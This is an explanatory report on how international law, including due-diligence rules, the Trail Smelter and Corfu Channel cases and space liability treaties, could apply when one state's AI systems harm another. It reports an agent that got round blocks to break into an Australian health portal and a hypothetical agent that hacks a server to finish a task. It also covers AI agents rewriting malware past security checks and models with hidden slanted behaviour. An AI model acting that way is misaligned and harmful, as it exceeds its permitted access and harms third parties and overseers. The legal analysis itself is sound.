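# International rules to stop one state's AI systems from harming other states, and the treaties and UN processes that could serve as models

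## How an AI system in one country can harm another

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that a company builds or runs in one country can harm people, firms and public bodies in another. Lawyers use the term "cross-border harm" for damage in one state that arises from an activity or system located in, or controlled from, a different state. AI can cause such harm through accidents, private crime or government policy.

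No treaty deals specifically with harm that an AI system in one country causes in another. A Council of Europe convention on AI, open for signature since 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But states have spent most of a century making rules for other things that cross borders, such as smelter fumes, falling satellites, radioactive fallout, genetically modified seed and malicious code. People who want rules for AI tend to borrow from those rules, and how much they can borrow depends a good deal on how the harm happens.

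### Four routes to harm

An AI system in one country can harm another by accident, or through loss of control. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on software or on the world, with little step-by-step direction. In June 2026 an agent belonging to the US company OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026), OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which its models looked up statistics about Australia. When the agent ran into blocks, it tried other ways in, reached non-public files and wrote its own files to an internal server. OpenAI discovered this in August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told Australian officials on 10 September.

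The damage looks small. OpenAI says the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no evidence of access to patient records. It is more troubling that the Australian government learned of the intrusion from OpenAI, more than two months after it happened. The government's own systems had missed the break-in, a failure that its investigation will also examine, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

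*It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, lists several other cases. They include a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face that OpenAI has acknowledged, and reports of more than 16,500 automated scans probing the United Nations for weaknesses.

Private misuse is the more familiar danger, since criminals have hacked across borders for decades, but AI agents make it cheaper. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who broke into the websites of more than 100 companies while doing almost none of the work. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, could watch because the hacker had left the control panel of an open-source agent platform exposed to the internet. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*, the hacker's instructions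 generally ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters, the agents tried more than 1,200 sites for an average of 23 hours each, and the model usage cost an estimated $50 per successful break-in.

The victims were mainly online stores in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Fagerland thinks the hacker probably combined Claude Code, a programming agent from the US company Anthropic, with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, though he could not be sure. If so, the hacker used both companies' products without their consent.

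Governments can use the same tools against each other. In December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US agencies, including networks that the CIA and FBI use, with an AI hacking tool called Artex. China denies it, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. A campaign by Russian-linked hackers, which Anthropic first reported, targeted more than 20 organisations, chiefly Ukrainian and European government bodies, diplomats and defence organisations, along with drone makers and their suppliers. Whenever security systems caught the hackers' malicious software, AI agents rewrote it until it got through, according to LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies*. People still directed the operation. Feike Hacquebord of the security company TrendAI concludes that state-backed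 attackers need access to advanced models but do not need to own them. If so, a rule that binds only the countries where developers are based would not cover many of the governments that use the models.

The last route is trade. A government or developer could build hidden or slanted behaviour into a model and export it. A coding model might insert security flaws whenever it works for a particular ministry, or a chatbot might give only the exporting state's account of a disputed border. The buyer cannot detect such behaviour by inspecting the model, which is a very large set of numbers, and testing covers only the situations the testers thought to try.

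Exported AI systems can also cause harm that nobody intended. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* gives the example of cancer-detection software that misdiagnoses patients across the Global South because its developers trained it on data from rich countries. A health ministry that sees only the wrong diagnoses may have trouble telling neglect from intent, and the law often treats the two very differently.

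### Who builds, who regulates and who buys

States face these problems from different positions. The leading US developers are private companies that keep most of their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) on servers they control and sell access to them. The developer therefore has records of what its model did and can cut a customer off. OpenAI could find the Australian intrusion in August because it could review its own models' activity. However, people outside the company may not hear of such a discovery.

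Chinese developers, DeepSeek among them, publish many of their models as open-weight: they release the trained parameters, so that anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. This is a boon to countries that cannot afford to train their own. It also means that the developer keeps no record of what users do and has no way to recall a copy. (Some US companies publish open-weight models too. The difference is one of commercial habit, and habits change.)

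The European Union has its own AI developers, but its influence comes mainly from regulation. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, so the EU can regulate American and Chinese firms without a treaty. But the Act may not cover an AI agent that breaks into a European hospital from a server abroad, because that agent may never have been put on the EU market.

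Other governments regulate AI more lightly. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks, testing tools and sector-specific rules, and India's 2025 guidelines are non-binding, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

Most states only import AI systems. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that many of these states lack the expertise and money to assess the systems they buy, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. They have also had little part in talks on AI governance. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at a UN dialogue on the subject in July 2026 had never before joined any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

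States that host AI developers would probably resist strict compensation rules and inspections, because they would face most of the claims and have to open their companies to inspectors. States that only import AI have few developers to protect, so they would probably want prompt notice of accidents and compensation for the harm.

### The legal terms

International law has no legislature, and its rules bind states in different ways. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that have consented to it. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as law, and it can bind a state that has never signed a treaty. A non-binding norm is a standard of conduct that states have endorsed politically but that creates no legal duty by itself. A government that ignores one may damage its reputation or lose its partners' goodwill, but the injured state has no legal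 claim based on the norm alone.

State responsibility is the set of legal consequences a state faces for breaching an international obligation. Mainly, the state must stop the breach and repair the damage. To establish responsibility, the injured state has to show that a breach occurred and that the conduct is attributable to the other state.

Legal attribution is the test for that second element. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, set out the main grounds for attribution in 2001. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as a ministry, an army or an intelligence service, and of bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority. It is also responsible for what people do on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own.

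That list does not include private companies going about their business. A state is not automatically responsible for what its companies do, even if it licenses, taxes or owns them. The hack of the Australian portal is not legally an act of the United States merely because OpenAI is American. The same rule applies to China, where many foreign governments suspect closer ties between companies and the state. An accuser would still have to prove that the state instructed, directed or controlled the company's conduct in the particular case.

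Technical attribution means finding out who carried out an act, and it usually has to come before legal attribution. The Artex case shows how large the gap between the two can be. A Chinese engineer released the tool in the summer of 2026 to help organisations defend themselves, and hackers adapted it, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. Researchers had counted more than 1,600 exposed Artex control panels by early November, so finding the tool on a network is weak evidence of who put it there. An FBI alert about Artex that month neither linked the tool to the breaches at US agencies nor blamed China for them. Microsoft had seen a China-aligned group use Artex against hundreds of organisations, but as Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* points out, that does not establish that the same group entered the US systems.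 Even if investigators identified the individual hackers, they would still have to show on whose behalf the hackers were working.

Even if investigators trace an AI agent's attack to a model and an account, they may still not know whether the account holder ordered it or the agent acted unprompted.

A state that is not responsible for a company's act may still be responsible for failing to prevent it. Under the no-harm rule of customary international law, a state must prevent activities under its control from causing significant harm to other states. The standard is due diligence, which means taking the measures that other states can reasonably expect. A government that supervised its AI developers sensibly has met this standard even if one of their systems harms another state.

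Liability without fault is a duty to pay for damage even when nobody broke a rule or was careless. The injured party has to prove the damage and its cause, but not fault. This helps victims who cannot inspect a foreign laboratory, but it is also why states have been slow to accept such liability for themselves. Where it exists between states, it generally rests on a treaty.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Inspectors visit sites, satellites photograph them, and states exchange declarations of what they hold. AI models are harder to count than missiles because they are files, which people can copy while leaving the original in place. Many proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore concentrate on compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models.

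### A bank in Barbados

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, which ended, as Berliner Zeitung noted, with a political appeal and no agreement. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, faced two questions there. Should a frontier AI laboratory have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados? And should her government have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency? Mottley said yes to both, allAfrica reports, and added that the power to stop has to be "a condition of the sale". (With an open-weight model there may be no sale to attach a condition to.)

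The question about payment can be tested on a hypothetical case in which a private company in state A develops a model and sells access to it. A customer in state B uses that access to run an agent and gives it an ordinary task. The agent breaks into the systems of a bank in Barbados, and the bank suffers a loss. Neither the developer nor the customer intended an attack, and neither government was involved.

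An AI agent might hack a bank even though nobody told it to. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* gives a similar example. A user tells her assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it, gets the data and leaks other people's personal information. In its written reasoning, the agent acknowledges that this is a serious step on which it would normally consult her, but she is asleep and the class might fill up. If the task were a payment and the server belonged to a bank, the same behaviour could lead to the Barbados case without anyone intending harm.

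The same article lists the parties that might be held responsible: the company that built the model, the makers of the tools around it, the platform, the cloud provider, the business that deployed the agent and the end user. Each controls only part of what happened. The fixed facts simplify this to a developer and a customer, but two parties are enough for a dispute.

In the United States, the dispute over who is liable is already under way. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill under which developers and operators of AI agents could face civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. One large provider's commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, Dickinson Wright reports. *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026) cites legal experts who say victims could try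 suing the developer or the company that deployed the agent under existing US law. Executives at the conference covered in the article did not agree on who should pay. Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, compared the matter to asking whether computer makers should be liable when somebody uses their devices to cause harm. That comparison fits the case of the hacker with 1,200 targets better than the bank case, in which no person chose the target.

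All of this concerns what companies owe under one country's law. A contract between the developer and its customer does not help the bank, which never signed it. A court in state A could order the developer to pay the bank in full without deciding whether state A owes Barbados anything. Barbados and state A have no treaty on AI accidents, so any duty state A already owes would have to come from customary law or from a treaty written for another purpose.

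## The duty to prevent cross-border harm, from the Trail smelter to AI

The customary rule that Barbados would most likely rely on comes from a dispute over smelter fumes. From 1896, a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, close to the US border, processed lead and zinc and emitted sulphur dioxide. In 1926 its owner, the mining company Cominco, raised the smokestacks to 409 feet to disperse the fumes. The prevailing wind then carried them down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, where they scorched crops and damaged forests.

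### How the courts built the rule

Cominco offered to compensate the American farmers or buy them out, but Washington State did not let foreigners own land, and in 1927 the farmers asked their own government for help. A joint US-Canadian commission recommended $350,000 in 1931. The farmers had expected far more, and the United States at first rejected the figure but later accepted it for damage before 1932. Under a 1935 treaty, the two governments sent the rest of the dispute to three arbitrators. The American side tried to prove "invisible injury", meaning stunted growth and lower food value in plants that showed no burns, but the arbitrators did not accept this claim. In 1938 they awarded $78,000 for visible burning in 1934 and 1936.

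In their final decision, in 1941, the arbitrators held that no state has the right to use its territory, or to let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. Lawyers still cite this principle. The arbitrators limited it to cases "of serious consequence" in which "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. They also required the smelter to control its emissions.

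Trail is weaker support than people often assume for the rule that a state must pay for harm its companies do to neighbouring states. Canada had accepted responsibility for the smelter before the arbitrators sat, so they never had to decide whether it would have owed anything otherwise. They found no international law on air pollution and drew on US court decisions in disputes between American states. They also set a high threshold for evidence and refused to count invisible injury. A bank may suffer a similar injury if an AI agent copies its customer records and leaves the originals intact.

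In 1949 the International Court of Justice, the UN court that decides disputes between states, stated the rule more generally, saying that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The case arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in 1946 and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who laid the mines. The Court still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched that coast so closely that it must have known about the minefield, and it had not warned the ships.

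UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a paper by the UN's disarmament research institute, derives two conditions from the judgment. The state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action on its part must have had a real chance of preventing or reducing it. Harmful acts starting on a state's territory do not by themselves prove that the state knew of them. The judgment helps a victim that cannot identify its attacker, as Britain never could, but it helps much less when the host government did not know of the attack beforehand.

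In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, the Court considered what a government must do before any harm occurs. Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina without first going through the joint commission that the two countries had set up by treaty in 1975. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), by the lawyer who led the International Law Commission's work on prevention, explains that the Court found Uruguay had broken its duties to notify and negotiate but not its duty to prevent pollution. The Court treated its declaration of the breach as a sufficient remedy, and Uruguay kept its mill.

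The Court also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment for industrial projects that risk significant cross-border harm. It held that due diligence includes enforcing rules as well as adopting them, so a government that passed a strict AI law but gave the regulator no staff would not meet the due diligence standard.

### The 2001 articles on prevention

By then the International Law Commission had set out the duty as a procedure. It put the subject on its agenda in 1978 and in 2001 adopted 19 articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles but has never turned them into a treaty. The articles themselves are not binding, though some restate customary law.

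The articles cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm to another state. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) says that "significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. The harm must have a real, measurable effect on, for example, health, industry or property. The risk can be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disaster. Selling AI agents to millions of customers is arguably near the high-probability end, even if any one task is very unlikely to go wrong.

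A state must authorise such activities, and any major change to them, in advance. The Commission's examples of a major change include "large-scale employment of new technology in an existing activity". Activities already under way also need authorisation, and the state may have to close down an operator that breaks the terms of its authorisation. For a frontier developer, this would mean a licence before release and perhaps another for each big upgrade.

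Before it decides, the state must assess the possible harm to people and property in other countries. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the countries likely to suffer it, share what it knows, and wait up to six months for their reply before deciding. If they object, it must consult them and look for a solution that balances both sides' interests. Pemmaraju stresses that it does not need their consent. If the talks fail, it can go ahead, but it must take their interests into account, and they keep any claim they may have if harm follows.

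This works for a chemical plant on a river, where everyone knows who lives downstream. An AI agent with internet access could break into a server in any country. State A, where the developer is based, would have to notify nearly every government in the world and then wait, in an industry that brings out new models every few months. Nor would the articles give Mottley her kill switch. Barbados would have a right to information and consultation but no right to stop the developer from operating. (Nothing in them prevents Barbados from setting its own conditions for access on its own territory.)

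The articles also require a state to warn others without delay in an emergency, which suits AI incidents better. In the Australian Medicare case, the US government would have had to warn Australia as soon as it knew about the break-in. But this duty would help little unless the government also required developers to report such incidents to it, because it could pass on only what it knew.

Where private companies carry out the activity, the International Law Commission limits the state's duty to setting up a suitable regulatory framework and applying it. The state does not have to run the activity or supervise it day to day, but it must take the care expected of a "good Government". The Commission expects more of rich states than of poor ones, and more where the hazard is greater, but every state must exercise a minimum of vigilance. States must also keep up with technological change, so supervision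 that was adequate for chatbots in 2023 may not be adequate for AI agents now.

Two disputes in the commentary bear on AI. In the Alabama arbitration of 1872, the United States claimed compensation because Britain had let a Confederate warship leave a British shipyard during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their own affairs. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a neutral state's duty to amend its laws when they were insufficient. On that reasoning, a government could not excuse itself by saying it had never given its regulators power over AI companies. After a disaster at a plant of the chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged, without a court's involvement, that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry with due diligence.

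Article 1 poses a difficulty for an AI case because it limits the articles to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission added these words to keep the subject manageable by excluding the harm that one country's monetary or economic policy can do to another. But the commentary goes further than that purpose requires. The activity itself must have a physical quality, and the harm must follow from that quality "in response to a natural law". In the Commission's example, the articles cover the risk that a weapons stockpile explodes by accident, but not the risk that somebody decides to use the weapons in a war.

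An AI agent that empties a bank account is a poor fit for this. Barbados could argue that a computer intrusion is nothing like an interest-rate decision, and that electrical signals obey natural laws as much as smoke does. But that reading seems strained, because almost any human activity would then qualify.

A better answer for Barbados is that the Commission restricted its articles for convenience and did not say that the customary duty has the same limit. A state can therefore lose the argument about article 1 and still claim under customary law, although it would have to show that other states accept a duty that wide.

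### Who pays: the 2006 principles

The 2001 articles concern prevention because states could not agree on who should pay for harm, and the Commission had put that question off. Julio Barbosa, who led the work from 1985 to 1996, first proposed that the state where the activity took place should pay even if it had done nothing wrong. Critics objected that the activities were lawful. Developing countries were also thinking of the Bhopal disaster, in which gas escaped from an Indian chemical plant controlled by the US company Union Carbide. As Pemmaraju recounts, they did not want to answer for risks that only a foreign parent company understood. A country that hosts a data centre for a foreign AI developer could make the same objection.

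In 2006 the Commission adopted principles that put the main burden of compensation on the operator. States should ensure that victims are compensated promptly and adequately. The operator should be liable without proof of fault and should carry insurance or other financial security. If that money runs out, the state should ensure that more is available. Foreign victims should have the same access to the state's courts as its own citizens.

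These rules would help the bank more than the law of state responsibility, because nobody would have to prove that a government had been careless. However, they are recommendations, and they have the same scope as the 2001 articles, including the limit to physical consequences. They also define the operator as whoever is in command or control of the activity when the incident occurs. With an AI agent, this could be the customer who set the task or the developer, whose servers run the model and who can shut it off.

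### The climate opinion and the Commission's new project

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states owe each other over climate change. It held that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm applies to the climate, and that the standard of due diligence there is "stringent". The Court rejected some states' argument that the no-harm rule covers only direct damage from one country to another and does not suit a problem with millions of sources. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and courts treat them as authoritative.

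According to the Court, due diligence means taking appropriate measures in light of the science, international standards and the state's own capabilities. It can include precautionary measures, risk assessments, and notifying and consulting other states. In *Due Diligence in International Law* (2025), Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand lawyer and member of the International Law Commission, notes the Court's view that a state may be responsible if it fails to pass the laws needed to limit emissions by companies and other private actors.

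The opinion helps a country that wants AI regulation. It weakens the excuse that too many states contribute to the harm for any one to be held responsible, and it confirms that a state can breach its duty by failing to regulate private companies. But the Court set a stringent standard because, in its view, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had put the risk beyond dispute. Governments approve the summaries of that panel's reports line by line, and no assessment of AI agents has that standing yet.

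The Court also declined to apply the "polluter pays" principle between states, though it left open the possibility that liability without fault may be developing for hazardous acts. It was dealing with the environment and did not say whether states have a wider duty to prevent other kinds of harm, as Ridings (2026) points out in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*. The opinion therefore does not settle whether the no-harm rule covers digital harm, or rule on AI.

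The International Law Commission may take up the wider question in its project on due diligence across international law, which began in 2025 and is led by Ridings. According to the Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026), her first report (A/CN.4/792, dated 4 March 2026) covers method, terminology and the material on due diligence since the late nineteenth century, and sets out questions for later work. UNIDIR says Ridings wants to identify elements common to all fields, potentially including information technology.

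The Commission debated the report in July 2026. One member, Mario Oyarzábal, warned against treating environmental law as the template for everything else. His *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (Oyarzábal, 2026) suggests distinguishing between a broad no-harm rule, a more specific duty of prevention in environmental law, and due diligence as the standard for judging whether a state has complied. On this view, the significance threshold and impact assessments belong to environmental law, but the underlying duty could apply more widely. He also wants the Commission to examine more closely what a state "ought to have known", since better technology raises how much a state can be expected to know.

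He discusses cyberspace several times in his speech but never AI. That may not matter much, because if the Commission concludes that the no-harm rule covers digital harm in general, the rule would cover a break-in by an AI agent even if it didn't mention AI. But the Commission is at an early stage, and it took 23 years to produce its 2001 articles.

### Does the law already oblige states to regulate AI?

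Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it could wipe out humanity. They accept that scientists disagree about how likely this is, but say that experts generally put the risk above zero. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible harm. They regard it as a general principle of international law, which would bind every state. They also cite human rights law, which requires governments to protect life as well as to refrain from taking it. Together, they argue, these rules require governments to act before there is proof of the danger.

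This argument is most open to challenge on the legal status of precaution. In the climate opinion, the Court listed precaution among the principles that guide the interpretation of other rules. Such a principle can affect what an existing duty requires, but it is hard to derive a new duty from it. Its best-known wording, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is also about environmental damage and calls only for "cost-effective measures". Druzin and colleagues themselves acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope.

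This objection is weaker than it seems, because their argument bases the duty on the right to life. Governments need precaution only to decide how to carry out that duty when the science is uncertain, which is roughly the role the Court gave it. The argument therefore depends more on human rights law. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, holds that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private parties. China has signed that treaty but never ratified it. The United States is a party but maintains that the treaty protects only people on its own territory. That position matters a great deal for an AI accident whose victims all live abroad, but hardly at all for extinction, which would also kill everyone in the United States.

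The harm must also be foreseeable. A risk above zero cannot be enough, because almost any activity carries one. The International Law Commission looks at what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known at the time. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, which suggests more than a bare possibility. The Commission also says that states must keep trying to identify which activities are dangerous, so a government that refused to look into the risk would have a weak case.

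What the argument does not establish is how much regulation the law demands. A government that tests frontier models and a government that bans them could both say that they were taking precautions. Proof of causation is less of a problem here than in a compensation claim, since the aim is to make states act before any harm occurs. (After an extinction there would be nobody to bring a claim.)

The argument is also of little use in the bank example, where nobody's life is at stake. For ordinary digital harm, a 2021 argument about cyberspace by the international lawyers Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias is more useful. In reply to sceptics who see no general duty of due diligence in cyberspace, they argue that states do not need a single new rule, because a patchwork of protective duties already applies whatever technology people use. It includes the Corfu Channel duty, the no-harm rule,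 and duties under human rights law and the law of war. Costa Rica argues similarly in its official position on international law in cyberspace, and considers that the no-harm rule also covers non-physical harm.

Coco and de Souza Dias argue persuasively that a duty still applies when someone breaches it using a computer. Their argument leaves open whether the no-harm rule ever covered purely financial or digital loss, and the decided cases concern smoke, mines and river water. Costa Rica's view is evidence of what one state accepts as law, but customary law requires acceptance by many more states. UNIDIR reports that governments still disagree about the legal status of due diligence in cyberspace, the knowledge it requires and how serious the harm must be.

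### The Barbados case under existing law

In the hypothetical bank case, the developer is in state A and the customer whose agent broke in is in state B, so Barbados has to decide whom to blame and for what.

Barbados cannot attribute the break-in to either state, because the developer and the customer are private and neither government directed them. It would have to argue that state A or state B failed in its own duty to prevent the harm.

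If Barbados relies on Corfu Channel, it must show that state A knew about the break-in and that the break-in violated a right belonging to Barbados. Nobody in either government knew about this agent, so the claim would probably fail. The claim would be stronger if the break-in lasted for days and Barbados had told state A about it on the first morning, because state A would then have known and could have ordered the developer to cut off the account.

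The no-harm rule suits Barbados better because it covers risks that a state ought to have foreseen. Barbados would have to persuade a court that the rule extends to financial loss, and show that the harm was significant. A theft of a few thousand dollars that the bank absorbs probably wouldn't count as significant, but a break-in that stopped card payments across the island for two days probably would, particularly in a small economy with few banks.

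State A now has a weak defence if it argues that the harm was unforeseeable, though that argument would have been strong a few years ago. The Medicare break-in showed that an agent can get into a foreign government's server while looking up statistics. It is enough that a properly informed government would have known that agents of this kind sometimes break into systems, even if state A did not foresee this bank or this task.

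Because state A's developer runs the model on its own servers, state A could have required it to test agents for unprompted hacking, keep records of what they do, report break-ins and suspend accounts. If state A had no such rules, or never enforced them, Barbados could argue that it fell short of due diligence. State A would reply that there are no accepted international standards for supervising AI agents, and that it did as much as other governments. This reply is serious because the Commission treats accepted standards as a necessary reference point. But the Commission puts the heavier burden of proof on the state where the activity takes place, so state A would have to show what it had done. It would owe Barbados nothing if it had sensible rules and enforced them.

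State B has a lighter duty, because its government cannot inspect a model on servers in another country and the customer's instructions were harmless. One could reasonably expect it to have a law against computer intrusion, to preserve the customer's records and to help investigators when Barbados asks. An open-weight model would shift more of the duty to state B, because the customer could run the agent on a machine there and state B would have the power to stop it. State A's last real chance to act would have been before the developer published the model.

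Even if Barbados proves a breach by state A, it must also prove that the breach caused its loss to get compensation. It has to trace the loss to the agent, for which it needs the developer's records and perhaps a court order in state A. It also has to show that proper regulation would have prevented the break-in. The International Court of Justice set a discouraging precedent in 2007. It found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but ordered no compensation because nobody had shown with sufficient certainty that the genocide would not have happened had Serbia done its duty. State A could similarly argue that testing might well have missed a rare failure. Barbados would have a far stronger case if the developer had already reported the same fault to state A's regulator and the regulator had let it keep selling the agent.

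Even without proof of causation, Barbados could ask for a declaration that state A broke the law, like the one Argentina obtained against Uruguay, and state A would have to bring its supervision up to standard. To claim the bank's losses, Barbados would have to prove causation, and a tribunal might reduce the sum if the bank had been negligent about its own security.

Barbados would also need a tribunal. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Barbados has accepted it in general terms, but the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none in force. If state A were either country, Barbados would have to negotiate or persuade it to agree to arbitration, as Canada agreed to in the Trail dispute. The bank would probably do better to sue the developer or the customer in a national court, where it would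 not have to prove that any government was at fault.

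## Space law: states that answer for private companies

Under customary law, state A can argue to Barbados that the developer is a private company whose conduct is not the state's own, and that the state supervised it as well as anyone could reasonably expect. In space law, states have largely given up the first defense for whatever their companies do in space, and the second for anything that falls back to Earth.

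### Responsibility for private companies

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. A company needs its state's authorisation, and the state must continue to supervise it. For example, the treaty forbids weapons tests on the moon, so if an American arms manufacturer held one there, the United States itself would be in breach of the treaty.

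The Soviet Union originally wanted to ban private companies from space, as law professor Jack Wright Nelson's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) recounts. It settled for a rule making states answerable for them, and the American delegate readily accepted the Soviet draft after a small change of wording. Private space companies were rare then, so the concession must have seemed minor, but they now carry out about 70% of launches.

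Lawyers still disagree about what counts as "national activities". The traditional reading, which matches how states behave, includes everything a state's companies do in space. A minority reading includes only activities that the ordinary rules would attribute to the state, and holds that the state's only duty regarding private companies is to authorise and supervise them. Nelson expects both readings to produce similar results, because a state cannot lawfully authorise what the treaty forbids, and a state that misses a breach has probably supervised badly.

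But if a company deceived a diligent regulator, the traditional reading would still make the state responsible, while the minority reading might not. This is the more important case for AI, since even a careful government cannot be sure that a model will behave in use as it did in testing.

### Paying for damage

Article VII of the same treaty makes states liable for damage that their space objects cause, but leaves open whether victims have to prove fault and how they can claim compensation. Governments answered those questions in the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), or Liability Convention. According to UNOOSA, the UN's office for outer space affairs, negotiations began in 1963 and the Convention entered into force in 1972.

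Liability falls on the "launching state", which is any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or whose territory or facility is used for the launch. One satellite can have several launching states. For example, if Brazil pays for a launch from French Guiana, Brazil and France are both launching states.

For damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, the launching state is "absolutely liable", meaning liable even without fault. In July 1979, days before the US space station Skylab came down over Australia, NASA's general counsel promised that claimants would have to show only that Skylab had caused the damage. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) reports that nobody was hurt and that Australia never made a claim. The launching state can escape liability only to the extent that it proves gross negligence or intent on the claimant's side. Compensation has no upper limit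 and must restore victims to the position they would have been in without the damage.

If one state's satellite damages another's in space, the victim must prove fault, which it need not do for damage on the ground. The usual justification is that anyone who launches a satellite has accepted some risk, unlike people on the ground. An AI treaty could similarly require proof of fault when the harm falls on a rival AI developer, but not when it falls on a bank. Fault in orbit is hard to prove. When a defunct Russian satellite and a working American one collided in 2009, neither government brought a claim under the Convention.

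States that launch an object together are jointly liable for the damage it causes. The victim's government can demand full compensation from any one of them, and the state that pays can then recover shares from the others. If two satellites collide and the wreckage falls on a third country, both launching states are liable to that country. They divide the compensation according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish fault.

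Only governments can claim under the Convention. If a falling satellite crushes someone's house, the owner must persuade a government to bring a claim, normally within a year of the damage or of identifying the launching state. The owner does not have to try the launching state's courts first. If diplomacy does not settle the claim within a year, either government can demand a claims commission of three members, one from each side and a chairman. The commission's award binds the two governments only if they have agreed that it should. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith, so a launching state can still decline to pay even though it has accepted liability without fault.

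### Cosmos 954

There has been only one formal claim under the Convention, according to the reference entry *Liability Convention* on the space site Orbital Radar. It concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite that carried a uranium-fuelled nuclear reactor. The Soviet Union launched the satellite in September 1977, and it began to behave abnormally within weeks. On 24 January 1978 it broke up over Canada and scattered radioactive debris across parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan.

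Moscow had given Canada no warning. The full Canadian claim, included in the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), describes the exchanges that followed. The Soviet ambassador said later that day that there should be no sizeable hazard, because the reactor was designed to burn up completely on re-entry. Canada asked urgent questions about the reactor and received some answers in March and more useful ones at the end of May. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, a few of them lethally.

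The search, Operation Morning Light, lasted until October, with a break for the spring thaw. The Canadian armed forces and the country's atomic energy regulator combed the area from the air and on the ground, with American experts and equipment. Canada turned down a Soviet offer to join the clean-up. The operation cost Canada almost C$14 million, but Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70. Schwartz and Berlin explain that the claim left out staff and equipment Canada would have paid for anyway, as well as interest and the American costs.

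The claim had a legal weakness because the Convention covers death, injury, and loss of or damage to property, and Canada was asking for the cost of a search. Canada argued that the radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that it had a duty to limit the harm by finding the debris. It also argued that the satellite had violated its sovereignty merely by coming down there. Schwartz and Berlin consider a claim for trespass alone "extremely weak".

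No tribunal decided any of this. After three rounds of talks in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million in "full and final settlement". Soviet officials had acknowledged that the debris was theirs, but the settlement contains no admission of legal liability and does not mention the Convention. The Soviet Union also did not concede that search costs count as damage. Canada got about half of what it had claimed and little more than a fifth of what it had spent.

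Still, a Cold War adversary paid, and Canada never had to prove that the reactor was badly designed, which is a better result than most victims of cross-border harm can expect under customary law. The question that the settlement left open would come up early under any similar treaty on AI. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, the main cost to Australia may well have been the investigation, and negotiators would have to decide whether such costs count. The Convention's definition of damage was written with falling debris in mind, so they would also have to decide whether copied records or a day without card payments count as damage to property.

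### Passing the cost to operators

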